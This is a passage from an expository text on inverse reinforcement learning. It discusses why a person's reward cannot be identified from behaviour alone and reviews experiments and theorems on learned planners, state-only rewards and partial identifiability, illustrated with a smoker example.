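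Observing a person on tasks with known rewards quickly excludes the standard degenerate planners. The indifferent planner returns the same policy for every reward, so it fails if the person acts differently in the same situation when the reward changes. The greedy planner fails if the person gives up an immediate reward for a larger one later. The negated planner −p fails as soon as the person does well at a task whose reward the observer knows.

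A simplicity prior on pairs still isn't enough to identify the reward. Let p′ be the same as the intended planner p, except that p′ returns p(R) when the reward is −R. The pair (p′, −R) fits the new task and all the earlier ones, unless −R was among the known rewards, in which case it may not fit them all. Its program is only slightly longer than the program for (p, R), because it already has to contain R to specify −R.

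The observer can avoid this by choosing the simplest planner that fits the known tasks before she considers the new one, then keeping that planner fixed while she looks for the new task's reward. An exception for −R would now make the planner longer by roughly the number of bits in R, without helping it fit the known tasks. Learning the planner is now an ordinary prediction problem, for which a simplicity prior works well. She still has to assume that the person plans in the new task as he did in the old ones, and somebody has to tell her what the old rewards were.

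Shah and colleagues tested this two-step method in 2019, in the same experiment with simulated demonstrators on grids. They trained a neural network on 7,000 of the demonstrators' policies and the true rewards, so that it could produce the policy from the reward. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards for the other 1,000 policies until its output matched those policies. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward obtained using the inferred rewards. The average is over twelve kinds of demonstrator.

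| How the network learned to plan | Average | Optimal demonstrator | Noisily rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 7,000 policies with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| From simulated optimal agents, then adjusted to the demonstrators | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| From simulated optimal agents only | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| From simulated noisily rational agents only | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |

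A wrong assumption about the planner could lose most of the reward. The method that assumed optimal behaviour recovered only 8.5% of it when the demonstrator was noisy. Knowing 7,000 rewards improved the average by only about three points over starting from a near-optimal planner. Shah and his co-authors suggest the gain was small because most of their demonstrators were close to optimal, which favours a method that assumes near-optimality.

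They also found that the neural network was a large source of error. When they replaced it with an exact planner, the rewards inferred from an optimal demonstrator earned 98.1% instead of 86.9%. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, and that the approach needed better planning networks.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoided the difficulty by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. On the 2019 grids, the network came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator and always did at least as well as the earlier method. This suggests that the known rewards already contained nearly all the information needed, and that the earlier method had failed to extract it.

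They also tried simulated robot arms. In one task, the robot had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. On a scale from 0 (the object is no closer to the goal than at the start) to 1 (it has arrived), the inferred rewards led to a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true reward and 0 or less for methods that imitate the demonstrator. In another experiment, the demonstrator reached for a point displaced from the goal, in the extreme case for the goal's mirror image. The network could correct for such errors as long as each wrong point corresponded to a single goal. A learner that has seen enough examples with known rewards can therefore infer the aims of a demonstrator who always goes the wrong way, whereas a simplicity prior can barely distinguish those aims from their opposites.

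The method needs a lot of labelled data. On the carrying task with demonstrators who circled a wrong position, it scored 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. The labels came from the simulator, which had access to the true rewards, and the researchers leave open how to get reliable labels when nobody knows the rewards in advance.

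Their guarantee also requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, which is a serious limitation for the smoker. An experimenter could pay him to solve puzzles and learn a great deal about how he solves puzzles for money, but he may plan differently when he passes the kiosk. Shah and his co-authors think it likely that people have different biases in different kinds of task.

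A planner that is nearly right may not be good enough either. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Hong and others that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, is more encouraging about biases that the observer understands. In one of its examples, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from the optimist than from the rational person.

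### Limits on what a reward may refer to

The reward R_π refers to the agent's own acts, which is partly why it looks contrived. One proposal allows only rewards for states of the environment, a rule that takes very few bits to write down.

The rule excludes some explanations. Suppose an agent always walks clockwise round a ring of three rooms, from A to B to C and back to A, although it could go either way each time. A rational agent leaving A prefers B to C only if being in B is worth more than being in C. By the same reasoning, C must be worth more than A, and A more than B. No values meet all three conditions, so no reward for being in particular rooms gives a rational agent a reason to prefer this walk, although R_π explains it easily.

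The rule also excludes the contrived reward for random policies, log π(a|s), in most environments. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an observer who knows that the planner is the softmax planner that looks ahead. Even unlimited data from one environment then leave the reward uncertain by a term of the form

Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)]

where Φ is any function of the state, β is the discount on future rewards, and s′ is the next state. Adding this term to the reward changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the agent's choices stay the same. If Φ(s) is minus the value of state s under the real reward, adding the term turns the real reward into exactly log π(a|s). The contrived reward and the real one therefore belong to the same family, and the data can't separate them. But log π(a|s) usually depends on the action, so an observer who allows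 only rewards for states can reject it.

Whether this restriction fully determines the reward depends on the environment. The lecture note shows that behaviour fixes a reward for states, up to an added constant, if and only if every non-constant Φ makes the term above depend on the action. This condition fails when something the person cares about is out of his control. For example, a hospital patient may get fish every Friday whatever he does, so his actions can't show whether he likes fish. Whether he likes it makes no difference to predictions of his behaviour, but a helper who takes over the menu needs to know.

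Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under a wide range of standard models of behaviour, every reward has a counterpart that fits the observed behaviour equally well but can imply very different behaviour after even a tiny change in the environment's dynamics or the discount. They find that restricting the possible rewards sometimes helps. For instance, one source of ambiguity disappears if rewards may depend on the state and action but not on the next state. But such restrictions mostly don't make the inference more robust to a wrong model of the planner.

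Observing more environments can also help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that contain the same kinds of cell in different layouts. Feedback in one grid leaves more rewards possible than feedback in the other, and a reward learned only in the less informative grid can fail in the more informative one.

These results assume that the observer knows roughly how the agent plans. If she doesn't, many contrived explanations satisfy the rule:

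- The zero reward doesn't refer to acts or to anything else.
- The negated reward −R refers to exactly the same states as R.
- The agent who falsely believes that any departure from his policy leads to a pit has a reward only for avoiding a state.
- Someone can still cut the program for π in two and store half of it in the numbers that the reward assigns to states.

Shah and colleagues already allowed only rewards for states, and this didn't rescue the versions of their method that started without a near-optimal planner.

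Requiring the planner to be rational and have true beliefs excludes the negated reward and the imaginary pit, but not the zero reward. Under the zero reward, every action is equally good, so a rational planner can break ties by following π. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, required the observed policy to beat every alternative by a margin. This excludes the zero reward, which provides no margin.

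The assumptions of a rational planner, a reward for states and a clear margin together exclude all of these contrived explanations. But they can also exclude the intended explanation. If a man buys cigarettes every morning and wishes he didn't, these assumptions imply that he wants to have cigarettes.

The rule about states also depends on what counts as a state. Armstrong and Mindermann allow a state to contain the whole history, including the agent's past acts. R_π can then return as a reward for states whose latest recorded act is the one π recommends. Excluding such records would prevent this, but it would also exclude things people care about, such as keeping a promise or not having lied. The smoker may want to quit by his own effort. If a helper quietly throws away his cigarettes every night, his lungs may end up the same as if he had quit himself, and a reward that depends only on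 his lungs would treat the two outcomes as equally good.
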